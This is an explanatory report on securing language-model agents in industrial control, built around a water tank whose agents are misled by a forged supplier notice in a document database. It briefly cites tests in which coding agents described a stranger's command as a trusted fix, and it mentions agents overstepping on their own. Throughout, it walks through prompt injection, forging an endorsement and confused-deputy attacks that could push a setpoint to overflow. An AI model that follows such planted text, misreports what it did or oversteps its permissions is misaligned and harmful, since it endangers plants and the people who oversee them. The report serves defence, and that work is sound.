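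*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent covers tool calls but not the text an agent writes. If the advisory agent tells an operator that the tank is only 60% full, it makes no tool call, and the operator may enter a higher setpoint by hand. The paper also warns that hostile tool results could cause Progent to loosen its own rules. The warning seems to describe an earlier version, because the current version requires approval for any new permission.

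### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Wang and colleagues argue that such defences often look practical because the usual tests contain few tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. By their count, 34 of the 41 defences can't support these tasks, because they accept only the user's request as a valid reason for an action. Almost all of the advisory agent's work at the tank consists of such tasks.

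The AgentPI test uses tasks in which an agent must rely on what it reads to fill in an input for its next tool call, choose between two actions, or calculate something. The attacks falsify the material it relies on. The defences Progent and Melon almost eliminated attacks that tried to make the agent use a different tool, but they were not much better than no defence against false inputs, false conditions and corrupted calculations.

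Progent also completed fewer than 30% of the harmless tasks in Wang and colleagues' test, compared with 81.4% in Choi and colleagues' test. The two tests used different tasks and models, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old. They may also have used the earlier version of Progent, so their result may not apply to the current one. The gap is still a reason for a plant to measure how many of its own harmless tasks are completed under a defence before choosing it.

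### Endorsement and how to attack it

Refusing a write can also cause harm. Suppose the real supplier discovers that the sensor does read 20 points high. The tank is only 60% full when the screen shows 80%, so the town has less water in reserve than its operators think. The supplier's genuine notice arrives through the same inbox as a forged one and gets the same label, so the software refuses the correction.

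Before the notice can be used, someone has to endorse it, which means deciding to treat that piece of untrusted data as trusted. Endorsement is the only step in these designs that changes a label from U to T. An attacker who can't get past the labels will therefore try to get a forgery endorsed, and how hard that is depends on what evidence the plant accepts.

| Who or what endorses the correction | What an attacker would need |
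|---|---|
| An agent that reads the notice | Text that persuades the agent's model |
| Software that checks the supplier's signature | The supplier's secret key |
| An engineer who reads the notice | A plausible notice, or the engineer's account |
| An engineer who measures the water depth | A way to falsify the measurement, or the engineer's account |

The first method undoes the protection because it again relies on a language model to judge whether the text is true. A signature check is much stronger, but it would also pass a notice that contains a misprint. The measurement is best because it doesn't depend on the notice. Once the engineer has measured a 20-point error, the plant can enter that result as trusted data and leave the notice labelled untrusted.

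An endorsement should cover as little as possible. It could record one correction for one sensor, the hash of the document behind it, the name of the engineer and an expiry date. Endorsing a sender or a whole database is quicker, but it also covers any data that later comes from that source. In SEAgent, a user who chose "always allow" after a genuine notice would also allow a later forged notice that took the same path.

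In Ji and colleagues' first API-Bank test, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both when an agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted in a real deployment. This broad endorsement would remove the false alarms, but anybody can edit Wikipedia, so it would also allow a stranger's text to influence a medical record.

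Small endorsements can add up. An engineer might accept a notice of a 2-point error without measuring anything, and ten such notices would move the setpoint by 20 points. A limit on the total correction since the last physical measurement would prevent this. The agents must also not have access to the account that endorses data, or an agent that was refused could endorse the notice itself.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

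All of these rules require software to identify the agent making each request. If the three agents at the tank share the connector's account, the SCADA server can't distinguish them, and the document agent effectively has permission to write setpoints. If each agent has its own identity and secret key, the connector can refuse the document agent while accepting the control agent. Staff can also shut out one compromised agent without stopping the others, and the logs show which agent made each change.

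The plant can run a service that issues short-lived credentials instead of relying on permanent passwords, which a thief can use until somebody changes them. When the control agent needs to change a setpoint, it proves its identity to the service and receives a signed token, a small file that might permit one write to this tank's setpoint, between 70% and 85%, within the next five minutes. The connector checks the signature, range and time before it passes the request on, so it would reject a token stolen the next day.

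Token expiry limits when someone can write a setpoint, but not how long the setpoint lasts. If an intruder uses a stolen token in its fourth minute, the PLC keeps the false value long after the token expires. The range of setpoints the token allows therefore matters more than its lifetime. The service can also fail, which stops the control agent from writing, but the PLC holds the last setpoint, so the tank can run without the service for a while.

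Tokens don't solve the confused deputy problem. After reading the false recommendation, the control agent would request a token in its own name and receive one, because it is the control agent. The token service has to consider the request's history as well as the agent's identity. It could require each request to carry its information-flow label and refuse to issue a token if the label is U.

It could also limit a request to the rights that everyone behind it has in common:

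R = R_operator ∩ R_advisory ∩ R_control

The operator and the control agent may both write the setpoint, but the advisory agent may only read, so R contains no right to write. This would block the forged notice, but also every other recommendation the advisory agent makes. To keep the advisory agent useful, the plant would have to give it a narrow right, such as requesting setpoints between 78% and 82%, and require the operator to request anything outside that range directly.

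An old PLC can't check a token or a label because its protocol has no field for either. The connector has to check them instead, but a program that can send messages directly to the PLC bypasses all of the connector's rules.

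## Network separation and human approval

A plant can separate its networks to close the routes that bypass the connector, and it can require human approval on the routes it keeps open. Government guidance on AI in industrial plants relies heavily on both measures.

### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber agency and their partners published four principles for using AI in OT. The guidance covers conventional machine learning as well as language models and agents, and it imposes no legal duties.

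| Principle | What it asks of plant owners | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn its particular risks, agree responsibilities with suppliers, and train staff to check its output | Operators know how to measure the water depth themselves |
| Consider AI use in OT | Compare AI with established technology, protect plant data, and find out what AI a supplier's product contains and how to turn it off | The owner asks whether a timer could choose the setpoint |
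| Establish governance and assurance | Assign responsibility, apply existing security rules, and test away from the running plant first | A named engineer answers for the control agent |
| Embed oversight and failsafes | Monitor inputs and outputs, involve people in critical decisions, and prepare for the AI to fail | The tank can run without any of the agents |

CISA is most cautious about AI that changes a process directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It advises owners to limit such control unless a person takes part. When AI updates control logic, a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state should trigger human involvement. CISA also says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

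When a plant decides which of a control agent's actions need human approval, it has to consider the value being set as well as the tool being used. For example, the agent uses the same tool to move a tank's setpoint from 80% to 81%, which is routine, and to move it to 100%, which could cause a flood.

CISA also wants any process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and it asks owners to set the level of performance that should trigger the switch. The fallback has to restore the 80% setpoint as well as disconnect the control agent, because the PLC would otherwise keep using the agent's last setpoint. If that was 100%, the tank would overflow even with the agent disconnected.

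The guidance works through a fictional case in which AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and the stated risk is that staff replace equipment too early. The example is of limited help to a plant that wants an agent to write to its controls, because people would have weeks to question a bad prediction but only ten minutes to question a bad setpoint at the tank.

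### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, an international series of industrial security standards, sets out a method for deciding which equipment may connect. Engineers group equipment with the same security needs into zones and list the conduits, or permitted channels, that the plant needs between them. They assess what an attacker could do through each conduit and block all other connections between zones. They also choose a target security level for each zone, from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

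Zones can be smaller than Purdue levels. For example, two tanks at the same Purdue level can belong to different zones, so that an intruder who reaches one can't reach the other.

The document agent and the advisory agent fit easily into an office zone, and the SCADA server and PLC into a control zone. The control agent is harder to place because it needs a conduit into the control zone wherever it sits. The conduit carries setpoints if the agent is in the office zone, and recommendations if it is in the control zone. An outsider can influence either one, which crosses the boundary through a channel the engineers approved. The firewall on that conduit can check which computers are communicating and by which protocol, but not whether the sensor reads 20 points high.

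Zones still remove unintended shortcuts, such as a direct connection from the document agent to the PLC. A zero trust design goes further by assuming that an intruder is already inside and granting no device or user access merely for being on the right network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, published in April 2026 with four other US departments and agencies, recommends controls as fine as separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. At the tank, such permissions could let the control agent's connection write the setpoint but not the sensor's calibration. That would block the tampering in the hot-weekend example, but not the forged notice.

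According to the guide, the blanket use of office methods in OT is neither reasonable nor feasible. The guide requires that operators keep their access in an emergency, and suggests special accounts with short lifetimes and strict auditing. It also warns that people can bridge air gaps and misconfigure virtual networks, so a plant has to keep checking that its zones are separate.

Other agencies have published similar advice. NCSC-NZ's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026) sets out eight principles as goals, not minimum requirements, so each owner decides how much separation is enough. In October 2026, the NSA issued zero-trust guidance for defence and national security systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the NSA warns that adding AI to operational technology creates new ways to attack it.

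### The buffer network and read-only copies

Many plants put a small buffer network, called a demilitarized zone, between the office and the control system, with a firewall on each side. No connection should run straight through it. Plant software sends readings to a server in the buffer, and office software reads them there, so the office never needs a login to the SCADA server.

CISA recommends pushing data out of the plant network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network, and using audited staging areas where data passes to business networks. If plant software sends the readings, the firewall can refuse every connection that starts outside, which it couldn't do if office software had to fetch them.

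The advisory agent could then read the tank's level from a copy, but the copy may be out of date. While the tank is filling, a copy that updates every five minutes may show 80% when the tank is already 90% full. Each reading needs a timestamp, and software should reject readings that are too old for the decision.

People sometimes need remote access to the plant, for example to diagnose a fault. CISA's zero-trust guide strongly recommends that they go through a jump host, a hardened computer in the buffer network that is the only way in from outside. The jump host can require a second proof of identity and record the session, which an old PLC can't do. Letting an agent use the jump host gives it the lasting inward access that CISA advises against. A relay in the buffer that forwards setpoints gives the agent the same access, and an intruder may take over the relay, as a model took over the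 gateway that held fourteen open sessions in Booz Allen's test.

### One-way gateways

An ordinary outward connection also carries replies back into the plant, so a compromised server outside could send harmful data in them. A one-way gateway, or data diode, prevents this in hardware. In a common design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing outside can send a signal back. Most network protocols require replies, so a computer on the plant side supplies them locally, and another on the office side rebuilds a copy of the data. The plant side receives no confirmation that the data arrived, so designers send it more than once or add error-correcting data.

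If all three agents run in the office network, a one-way gateway prevents the control agent from changing the setpoint. This works whether the agent follows a forged notice, obeys an intruder or oversteps on its own, and it doesn't depend on someone writing the right rule. But remote engineers lose the same access. The owner of a water network with dozens of unstaffed sites may find that unacceptable, because someone would have to drive to each site to change a setpoint.

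The table shows what each measure does when the agents are in the office network.

| Measure | Edge it cuts | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Zones and conduits | None of the five, but it removes unplanned shortcuts | A false setpoint on a permitted conduit |
| Buffer network | Control agent → setpoint, if nothing in the buffer forwards writes | Writes that a relay passes on |
| Read-only copy | None of the five, but the advisory agent no longer needs a plant login | False advice based on true readings |
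| One-way gateway | Control agent → setpoint | False advice that a person acts on, and files that people carry in |

With the gateway in place, the advisory agent can still read the forged notice and recommend a setpoint of 100%. If the operator enters that setpoint at a screen inside the plant, the tank overflows. The gateway has worked as intended, but the operator has restored the connection it removed by manually entering the agent's recommendation into the control system.

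A plant also needs manuals, software updates and safety notices from outside, and if the network can't deliver them, someone brings them in on a USB drive. CISA's zero-trust guide calls removable media a significant route for attackers because so many OT systems are isolated. It recommends encrypting the data, verifying signatures, restricting who may use such drives and auditing their use. Opening files first on an isolated test computer also helps against malware. These measures would not catch a false statement in a PDF that contains no malware, unless the plant requires the supplier's signature.

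Suppose a technician carries the forged notice into a plant where the database and all three agents run on local computers. Every connection from the database to the setpoint is then on the plant's side of the gateway, so the gateway blocks none of them. Local hosting protects plant data, but it can also bring the agents closer to the controls. A plant could avoid this conflict by hosting the agents on its own computers in the office network, outside the gateway.

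### What an approver needs to see

If the control agent stays connected to the plant, a person can still stop a bad write. Approval is best placed at the last step, between the control agent and the setpoint, because someone who approves the advisory agent's recommendation earlier may never see what the control agent sends.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance on agents in office IT that Australia's cyber agency (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from four other countries, treats human approval as one of several controls. People can also watch an agent and interrupt it, or audit its work afterwards and reverse it. The guidance says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a control agent misled by the forged notice could class a setpoint of 100% as a routine correction and apply it without requesting approval.

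The approval screen has to show enough for a person to disagree. For the tank, it could show the following:

- the present setpoint, 80%, and the requested one, 100%
- the physical result, which is that the tank will be full in about ten minutes
- the evidence for the change, in this case one unverified supplier notice
- the latest measurement that doesn't depend on that notice, such as Monday's manual check

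Ordinary software should produce these lines from the request itself. If the agent writes the explanation, it may describe a stranger's command as a trusted fix, as the commercial coding agents did in tests by Choi and colleagues.

Some requests also need approval through a formal change process. The forged notice reports a sensor error, which is a matter of calibration, and many plants already have a formal process for such changes. In the process CISA describes in the zero-trust guide, engineers check that the change makes sense, a safety review looks for new hazards, and operations and maintenance staff consider its effects before a manager authorises it. A safety reviewer would ask what happens if the notice is wrong, whereas an operator who sees only a new setpoint has little reason to ask. The formal process is slower, so it would delay a needed correction if the notice were genuine.

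### Time and the number of requests

The operator has time to decide because the PLC keeps holding 80% while the request awaits approval. If nobody answers, the request should expire. A process that is already moving towards danger may not leave time for approval, which is a reason to protect it with equipment that acts without approval.

After a mistaken approval, the operator has ten minutes to notice and restore the old setpoint before the tank overflows. That may be too short if several people have to agree. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds, while deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour. His comment concerns attacks on computer networks in general, but an hour's delay at the tank would mean 50 minutes of overflow at 2 cubic metres a minute,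 or 100 cubic metres of water. CISA's zero-trust guide recommends deciding beforehand when to disconnect systems and who may do it without asking anyone else.

The number of approval requests matters as much as the time for each. Suppose one operator approves setpoints for 20 tanks, and the agent adjusts each tank every 15 minutes. The operator would receive a request every 45 seconds, or 960 in a 12-hour shift. Nobody could check the evidence for each one and also watch the plant.

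Software could pick out the suspicious requests, but false alarms would then outnumber real ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the software flags 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. The chance that a flagged request is harmful is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

or about one in 22. An operator who dismisses every flag will be right 21 times out of 22, and will learn to do so quickly. CISA advises owners to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of true ones for this kind of reason, and warns that wrong alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

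A fixed range reduces the operator's workload better than a more sophisticated alarm. If the agent may move the setpoint between 78% and 82% without approval, the operator might see a few requests a month, each unusual enough to deserve attention. The whole range has to be safe, because nobody will review changes within it.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

People tend to accept a machine's advice even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it more often than students who had only the instruments. Many also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

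The experiment tested students in a simulator, and the aid was much simpler than a language model. An operator who has run the same tank for ten years may be harder to mislead, but an agent that explains itself in fluent prose and cites a document may be more persuasive than a warning light. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect in a control room than for its size.

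Approval fatigue is a separate problem. People stop examining requests when there are too many of them. The fictional engineer in the WinCC demonstration had turned off the prompts for this reason. CISA's December guidance warns of over-reliance on AI and the loss of manual skills, but doesn't measure either. A plant could check whether its operators still examine requests by occasionally inserting a harmless one with an obvious error and counting how many operators reject it.

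Operators who lose their skills are also less able to fall back to manual operation. If the agents have chosen every setpoint for three years, a new operator may never have run the tank without them. CISA recommends maintaining manual skills, and one way would be to turn the agents off for one shift every month.

### Checking against something the forger can't reach

A careful, well-rested operator can still approve the wrong setpoint. If the operator doubts the request for 100% and opens the cited document, they will find the forged notice. It matches the agent's recommendation because the recommendation was based on it, so the check doesn't reveal the error.

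The value of a second check depends on whether it can fail for the same reason as the first. If M is the event that the notice misleads the agents and E is the event that the operator's check misses the error, the chance of a false setpoint is

P(M and E) = P(M) × P(E | M)

Suppose the notice misleads the agents half the time. If the operator measures the water and gets one measurement in 20 wrong, the chance that the agents are misled and the operator also errs is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If the operator relies on the notice instead, P(E | M), the probability that the operator errs when the agents are misled, is close to 1. The combined chance then stays close to 0.5, so approval adds a delay but very little safety.

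| Check | Source of the information | Exposes the forgery? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the cited notice | The forger | No |
| Ask another agent that searches the same database | Partly the forger | Unreliable |
| Look at the level on the screen | The disputed sensor | No |
| Watch how fast the level rises | The disputed sensor | No |
| Call the supplier on the number in the contract | The supplier | Yes, if the supplier knows its notices |
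| Read a second sensor of a different type | The water | Yes |
| Read a sight glass or measure the depth | The water | Yes |

An operator who knows how much water the pump delivers still cannot detect a constant sensor error by checking the rate of rise. A sensor that always reads 20 points high still shows a rise of one point every 30 seconds, because the error cancels out when the operator subtracts one reading from another.

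ASD's ACSC rightly recommends confirming critical outputs against multiple sources, and also suggests using redundant agents that check one another's work. Redundant agents may catch an invented number or an arithmetic error. They are much less effective against poisoned data, because three agents that read the same poisoned notice can all reach the same wrong conclusion.

A sight glass is a transparent tube on the side of the tank in which the water stands at the same height as the water inside. If the tank is 5 metres tall, a 20-point error is a metre of water, which is easy to see. When the screen shows 80%, the water in the tube will stand at 4 metres if the sensor is right and at 3 metres if the notice is right. The operator can check this without relying on a document or an agent. CISA's December guidance likewise suggests training staff to check AI output with other sensors and their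 own senses.

These checks have practical limits. A sight glass can clog, and a remote tank may be an hour's drive away. A second sensor can send its reading immediately, but it isn't independent if a technician calibrated it to match the first, or if the control agent's account can change the scaling of both. An operator may reasonably skip the trip for a small change, but if a single notice is the only basis for raising the setpoint from 80% to 100%, it can stay at 80% until someone has checked the tank.

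### The case for letting agents act

Every approval takes time and attention, and the people who give it make mistakes too. Plants already let machines take some actions without approval. Nobody approves each start of the tank's pump, and the plant would work worse if somebody had to. Supporters of direct agent control can fairly ask why a setpoint change should need approval.

The PLC follows a fixed rule that engineers have tested, while an agent's choice depends on whatever text it has read. The case for agents is strongest where decisions are too frequent for people and too varied for a fixed program. For example, one operator might oversee 20 tanks at night, with one pump out of service and electricity prices that change every hour. An agent could fill the tanks when electricity is cheap and take account of a maintenance note that a conventional program couldn't read. Speed is a weaker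 argument for agents close to the physical process, because the PLC already responds faster than a language model can.

Government agencies that support the use of agents attach conditions. ASD's ACSC recommends starting with restricted access, giving an agent more independence in stages, and withdrawing it when the agent fails. In a July statement on agents in cyber defence (ASD, 2026), its parent agency encourages organisations to adopt AI but wants human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Neither agency was writing about setpoints, and ASD's ACSC says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until standards mature, ASD's ACSC puts reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

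Small changes to the tank's setpoint could meet these conditions. If the agent can choose only values from 78% to 82%, a bad choice wastes some electricity and the next choice can correct it. A setpoint of 100% doesn't meet them, because it could flood the pump room, and returning the setpoint to 80% wouldn't remove the water.

The owner also has to show that an agent is better than simpler alternatives. NSA (2025), in its summary of the December guidance, advises using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. For a single tank, a timer that raises the setpoint to 82% at night and lowers it to 78% in the morning would capture much of the saving from cheap electricity without reading supplier notices, which could be poisoned.

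## Physical protection that does not depend on the agents

Once the forged notice has misled the agents and the operator has approved a setpoint of 100%, no one else reviews the setpoint. Equipment can still keep the tank from overflowing, because a float rises with the water even if the agents and the operator are wrong about the level sensor.

Without such equipment, the tank fills by 2 percentage points a minute, passes 90% after 5 minutes and overflows after 10. Engineers can install protection that acts at several stages before the overflow.

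| Protection | Effect | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint limit of 85% in the PLC | Rejects 100%, so the tank stays at 80% | A changed PLC program, another way to start the pump, or a false sensor calibration |
| High-level switch at 90% | Cuts the pump's power after 5 minutes | A stuck float, a welded contact, or a bypass that someone forgot to remove |
| Overflow pipe | Carries water to a drain after 10 minutes | A blockage, or a pipe too narrow for the pump |

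### Limits in the controller

A PLC can handle an out-of-range setpoint in two ways. It can clamp the value, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe clamping as a way to keep any controller's output within what the equipment can carry out. For a permitted range of 70% to 85%, the rule is

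σ(w) = max(70, min(85, w))

where w is the requested setpoint. A request for 100% becomes 85%, so the forger still gains five points. The PLC can instead reject the request, keep the old setpoint of 80% and raise an alarm. Rejection is the better choice here, because a request so far outside the range suggests that something is wrong.

Limiting how fast the setpoint can change gives staff more time. If the PLC lets it move by only one percentage point an hour, going from 80% to 85% takes five hours. The PLC has to limit the total movement per hour, not just the size of each write, because an agent could otherwise make twenty small changes in a minute. Operators may need a local override for when they have to fill the tank quickly.

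The limits belong in the PLC's program as constants. If they sit in memory that the SCADA server can write to, the control agent's account may be able to change them. An attacker who can reprogram the PLC can still change the constants. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) note in *S3A* that the Stuxnet worm reprogrammed PLCs to run motors outside their normal speed range and hid the changes from engineers.

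A setpoint limit also doesn't protect against a false sensor calibration like the one in the hot-weekend example, so the next layer of protection needs its own way of detecting the water.

### Interlocks and relief devices

An interlock is a fixed rule or device that blocks or stops an action when a physical condition is unsafe. For example, a lift has one that keeps its doors shut while it moves. Engineers can write an interlock into a PLC's program, but a fault in the PLC or an intruder's changes to it can then disable the interlock.

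The tank's high-level switch is hardwired. When the water reaches 90%, a float opens a contact in the circuit that keeps the pump's power on, and the pump stops. The switch has no network connection or program, and it doesn't use the disputed level sensor. A broken wire also opens the circuit and stops the pump, so it doesn't leave the tank unprotected.

A relief device lets excess material out, usually without electricity. In a relief valve, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure overcomes it. The tank's equivalent is an overflow pipe, which has to carry everything the pump delivers. If the town draws 1 cubic metre a minute while the tank gains 2, the pump is delivering 3. The pipe must carry all 3 if the tank is full and the town stops drawing water. The overflow wastes some water but keeps the pump room dry. A chemical plant can't safely release toxic gas into the air, so its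 relief valves may need to lead to a flare or a scrubber.

### Safety instrumented systems and their standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety equipment, and IEC 61511 applies it to safety instrumented systems in process plants. Under both, engineers identify the hazards, decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and design, test and maintain the whole function from sensor to actuator.

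The standards grade functions by safety integrity level. For a function needed no more than about once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A switch that has failed looks the same as one that has had nothing to do, so regular testing matters. If hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate of λ a year and staff test the switch every T years, the average probability of failure is roughly

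PFD ≈ λT / 2

With 0.02 faults a year and annual tests, this gives 0.01. Testing every second year doubles it to 0.02. The fault rate has to include the float, the wiring and the contactor that cuts the pump's power, because a working float can't stop a pump whose contactor has welded shut.

### How often the tank should overflow

In a layer-of-protection analysis, engineers start with how often something pushes the plant towards an accident and multiply by the probability that each layer fails. Suppose a stuck relay or a mistyped value drives the tank towards overflow once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the high-level alarm one time in ten, and the switch fails one time in 100:

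0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is one overflow in 10,000 years. The calculation leaves out the PLC's setpoint limit, because a faulty PLC could start the overfill and disable its own limit at the same time.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm sounds at 88% and the operator asks the advisory agent about it. The agent finds the forged notice and answers that the sensor reads 20 points high, so the tank is only 68% full. The operator lets the pump run. An operator who relies on the poisoned database earns no credit as a layer:

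0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

Overflows are now ten times as likely, although no equipment has changed. The relay could have stuck for ordinary reasons. A forged notice can stay in the database for years without causing a setpoint change and still remove a layer of protection against an accident.

If the switch is also out of service, as it was when the pump contractor's technician asked about it, the expected overflow rate is the original demand rate of one in ten years. A plant should therefore repeat the analysis when it installs an agent. CISA says that adding AI to an OT network inevitably creates new failure states, and asks owners to include them in their functional safety procedures. One such state occurs when an operator and an agent are both wrong for the same reason.

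### Why attackers do not follow failure rates

The figure of 0.1 demands a year would come from experience with relays, sensors and people, so it doesn't account for how often someone forges a supplier notice. Once an attacker has decided to overfill the tank, the demand is certain, and the attacker can repeat it.

The figure for the switch is even less useful against an attacker. An average failure probability of 0.01 may mean that the switch works perfectly except for about three and a half days a year. A random fault seldom falls on those days, but an attacker who has read the safety study can wait for them, which makes the probability that the switch fails during the attack close to 1. If the operator is also misled, every factor in the calculation is close to 1.

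For deliberate attacks, engineers have to ask which layers one person could disable together, and what access and knowledge that would take. IEC 61511 has required a separate security risk assessment of safety systems since its second edition in 2016. The hardwired switch does well in such an assessment because the forger, who can mislead the agents just by sending a document, would have to visit the tank to tamper with the switch.

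### The Simplex design

A fixed switch is enough for one tank. In a more complicated process, the safe limit may depend on several measurements, and engineers may want a sophisticated controller to run the process most of the time. The Simplex design lets them use such a controller even if they can't verify it.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. One program is fast but too complex to verify, and another is slow but proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is late or wrong, the system uses the slow program. The final list is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

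A control command is harder to check, because there may be no known correct command to compare it with. Simplex checks whether the plant could still recover after carrying out the command. It has three parts: a complex controller, a simple safety controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its advanced flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

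A plant can be within its limits and already beyond recovery. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. If the car is a distance d from the wall, moves at speed v and can brake at a rate of at most a, it can still stop only if

v² ≤ 2ad

Let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the safety controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. Given the present state x and a requested command u, the decision module predicts the next state F(x, u). It passes the command if

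F(x, u) ∈ R

and otherwise uses the safety controller's command.

Suppose the tank had a slow inlet valve in place of the switch. The decision module checks the level L once a minute, and the valve takes up to two minutes to close. After a check, water could flow in for another three minutes and add 6 points. The module can therefore let filling continue only if

L + 6 ≤ 100

so it must start closing the valve by 94%. Starting at 90% leaves a margin for measurement errors.

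The agents could serve as the complex controller, since the decision module doesn't depend on their reasons for choosing a setpoint. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the safeguard during operation for systems built on large AI models, because realistic systems can't yet be completely verified. The paper sets out a research agenda, so it is not evidence that combining Simplex with such models works in a plant.

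### What must be proved

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Each would have a specific meaning at the tank.

| Property | Meaning | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part | No agent's account can change the decision module or its sensor |
| Timeliness | The simple part always runs on time | The check happens every minute, even if the network is overloaded |
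| Fault tolerance | The simple part works despite every fault the designers assumed | The valve closes even if the agents' software has crashed |

They must also show that the safety controller can recover from every state in R, and that the prediction F matches the plant. If a contractor installs a larger pump that raises the level by 4 points a minute, three minutes of flow adds 12 points. The limit then has to fall from 94% to 88%, and a module that still uses the old figure will act too late. A module that reads the tank's ordinary level sensor will also get wrong readings if the sensor is falsely calibrated.

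*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Mohan and colleagues therefore put the two trusted parts on separate hardware, so that malware with full control of the main computer can't alter them. They assume that only authorised engineers can reach this hardware and that nobody updates it remotely.

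Their system also measures how long the control program takes to run. On a test rig that balanced a pendulum, it could detect a change of 0.6 microseconds. The method works because control programs run with very regular timing. It could help detect a tampered controller but not a misled language model, because a model's response time varies anyway.

Some safety controllers are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the controller. The backup controller proposes a way to reach a safe state, and the system stores the latest proposal that passed the check. If a later proposal fails, the system follows the stored one. In the paper's case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft never collided, even though neural networks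 sometimes gave them unsafe commands. Engineers still have to prove that the check is correct.

A related system saved an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft went into a dive, and the system automatically rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. Similarly, if a plant's high-level switch trips every week, someone will eventually bypass it. Setting the tank's switch at 90% leaves five percentage points between it and the highest permitted setpoint.

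### The Triton attack

In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the controllers of a safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The attackers moved from the office network through the OT network to the safety system. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017), which summarises a report by the security company FireEye, adds that they had remote access to a workstation used to program the safety controllers.

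The malware changed the controllers' running firmware in memory. According to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), it let the attackers alter memory and run their own code on demand. These controllers have a physical key switch meant to prevent reprogramming during normal operation. A government update quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018) said the malware could run code whatever the position of the key. Removing the key after the infection would therefore not have restored the protection.

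Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down. The FBI attributes this to bugs in the malware, and the US Department of Justice reports two automatic emergency shutdowns. The safety system failed safely, but only the attackers' own mistakes exposed them. Without those bugs, the malware might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its safety system.

Disabling a safety system doesn't cause an accident on its own. In a report quoted by SecurityWeek, US officials warned that physical harm could follow if attackers degraded the control and safety systems at the same time. At the tank, the forged notice would degrade the control system, but the attacker would still need the switch to fail.

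Triton predates agents of this kind, and published accounts mention no forged documents. After the August attack, though, the attackers broke into a file server to look for documents on how the plant had responded. According to a FireEye report cited by CERT-EU (2019), the same group was in a second facility's networks for almost a year before it reached the safety workstation. A searchable store of incident reports and safety studies might have helped the group get there sooner.

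### Keeping the safety system apart

The FBI recommends placing safety systems on isolated networks and never connecting their programming workstations to any other network. Data should leave through a one-way gateway, and controllers should stay in locked cabinets. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises removing and securing the key that sets a controller's mode, and displaying an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode.

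This advice doesn't mention agents, but it leads to several rules for a plant that has them:

- No agent has an account, tool or connector on the safety network.
- No agent runs on a computer that engineers use to program safety controllers, because it would work with the engineer's permissions.
- Agents receive the safety system's status only through the one-way gateway.
- Engineers take trip settings from a signed master document, not from a retrieval database.
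- A named person authorises every bypass, and each bypass has an expiry date.

Products that combine ordinary control and safety functions make the first two rules harder to follow, because an engineering tool for one may also have access to the other.

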